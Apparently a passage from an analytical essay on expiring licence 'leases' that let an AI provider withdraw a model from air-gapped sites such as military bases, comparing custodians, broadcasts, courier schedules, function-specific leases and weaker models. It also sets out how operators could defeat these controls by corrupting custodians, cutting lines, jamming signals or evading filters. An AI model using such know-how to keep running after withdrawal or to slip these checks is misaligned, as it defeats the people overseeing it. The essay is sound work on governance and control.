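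A lease is less useful against misuse at the isolated site itself, because the provider probably won't hear of it. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, but if a unit had used it that way, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from a leak or a whistleblower. A lease is most useful when the provider learns of a problem from elsewhere, such as its own laboratory or a customer with a network connection.

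Some operators have their own reasons to want an expiry date. If an enemy captures a military base, its commanders would want the model there to stop working, as the owner of Perlman's spy ship wanted its files to become unreadable. A lease that their own headquarters renews could do this. It would suit a military much better than one controlled by an outsider, but it would not let the provider withdraw the model from the military itself.

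### Five ways to shorten the delay

The table applies each remedy to the site with monthly deliveries and a 70-day lease.

| Remedy | Longest run after withdrawal | Whom it asks people to trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 days | Nobody new |
| Custodian who releases weekly leases | about 8 days | The custodian |
| Receive-only broadcast with a one-week limit | 7 days | Whoever runs the transmitter |
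| Weekly courier and two-day review | 16 days | Nobody new |
| 14-day leases for risky functions | 14 days for those functions, 70 for the rest | Whoever separates the functions |
| Weaker model | 70 days, or no limit without a lease | Whoever judges the model safe enough |

The provider gives the ten weekly leases to a **custodian at the site**, who loads one each week. If the provider withdraws the model, it phones the custodian, who destroys the unused leases. If the call takes a day to get through and the custodian has loaded a new lease in the meantime, the model runs for about eight days after the withdrawal.

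The provider should give the custodian leases that it has already signed and dated, and keep the signing key itself. An operator who bribed or threatened the custodian could then get only the leases for those ten weeks, which would return the delay to 70 days, no worse than before. If the custodian had the signing key and was corrupt, they could renew the model for years.

A hostile operator might instead cut the custodian's phone line. If the custodian has been told to keep loading leases until ordered to stop, the model runs for the full 70 days. If the custodian has been told to stop after a week without contact, a storm could shut down an honest operator's site. A runtime has the same problem, but a custodian who lives on the base can usually tell a storm from an operator who has just disconnected one phone.

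The operator has to accept a person in its building who can stop its model within a week. Both the operator and the provider would prefer that person to be their own employee. Anthropic's engineers with security clearances can work on deployed models only if the Department grants them access, and only under its direction and oversight. A custodian working on those terms could not refuse the Department anything. An outside inspector might be acceptable to both sides, but would need a clearance and some protection from dismissal.

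The provider could also encrypt the leases so that any two of three custodians can open the next one. The site could then keep running if one custodian fell ill, and the operator would have to corrupt two people.

The provider could broadcast a daily signal that the site receives without sending anything out, which would address most of the secrecy objection. If the model stops once the latest signal is a week old, a withdrawn model runs for at most seven days, provided the runtime can tell the time independently.

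Many secure sites would refuse to install the receiver, because even a radio antenna or a cable that carries data only inwards could let in hostile data, and a strict site would no longer call itself air-gapped. In a war, an enemy who jammed the broadcast for a week could also stop the model at every base in range without attacking any of them. The provider could set the limit at a month, but then a withdrawn model could keep running for a month.

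The signal also has to list the sites that may continue, or the provider couldn't withdraw the model from one site without stopping them all. It could identify each site by a random number, so that listeners don't learn who the customers are.

Weekly courier trips alone would shorten the lease from 70 days to 24. If security staff also cut the review from ten days to two, the lease would fall to 16 days. A ten-day review limits the benefit of more frequent trips, since even daily ones would leave a 12-day lease.

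A lease is a tiny file in a fixed format, so checking it should take much less time than checking new software. The operator could agree to examine leases separately, on their own disc. The site could also arrange for an emergency courier to come within five days of a missed trip, instead of waiting a month. With monthly deliveries and the ten-day review, the emergency courier would shorten the lease to 45 days.

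This remedy requires the least new trust, but weekly service means 52 trips a year instead of 12, and every disc is another chance to bring in malware. The trips are cheap for an office in a city but may be impossible in Antarctica.

The provider could license ordinary functions for 70 days and the riskiest ones, such as running many agents at once, for 14. But the short lease has to reach the site by the same courier. If the provider signs it on day 0 and the runtime loads it on day 10, the site can use it for four days and then has to wait for the next month's lease. Short leases might suit tasks the operator can plan ahead, or a site with a custodian.

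The provider also needs a way to separate the functions. This is fairly clean if the risky skill is in an adapter with its own key, like those of Cai and colleagues, or in a tool that the runtime controls. If the skill is in the main weights, the runtime can only try to block requests for it, and users may get around the filter.

Military customers may dislike special leases for sensitive functions most. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted the Department to call in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's prohibitions, and these leases would make such a call a technical requirement.

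**Weaker models for isolated sites.** The provider could keep its most capable model on connected machines and send isolated sites an older or smaller one. A withdrawn model would keep running for just as long, but it could do less harm. The operator could use the model without outside interruption, and the provider would rely on its own judgment that the model is safe enough to leave there.

That judgment may be wrong, since a model could be withdrawn for a capability that the first tests missed. The remedy also has a commercial problem, because a customer who wants the best model won't be satisfied with last year's. Department officials had called Claude "far and away the best" AI model.

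The World Economic Forum article argues that an open model's risk should be measured by how much new capability its release creates, and the same test works for a lease. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withdrawing the provider's copy removes very little risk, so the provider might as well deliver it without an expiry date. A 70-day lease, with the custodian or extra courier trips needed to shorten it, is worth the trouble only for a model well ahead of the open ones. If the customer still refuses any outside control over such a model, the provider has to decide before delivery whether it could leave the model there permanently.
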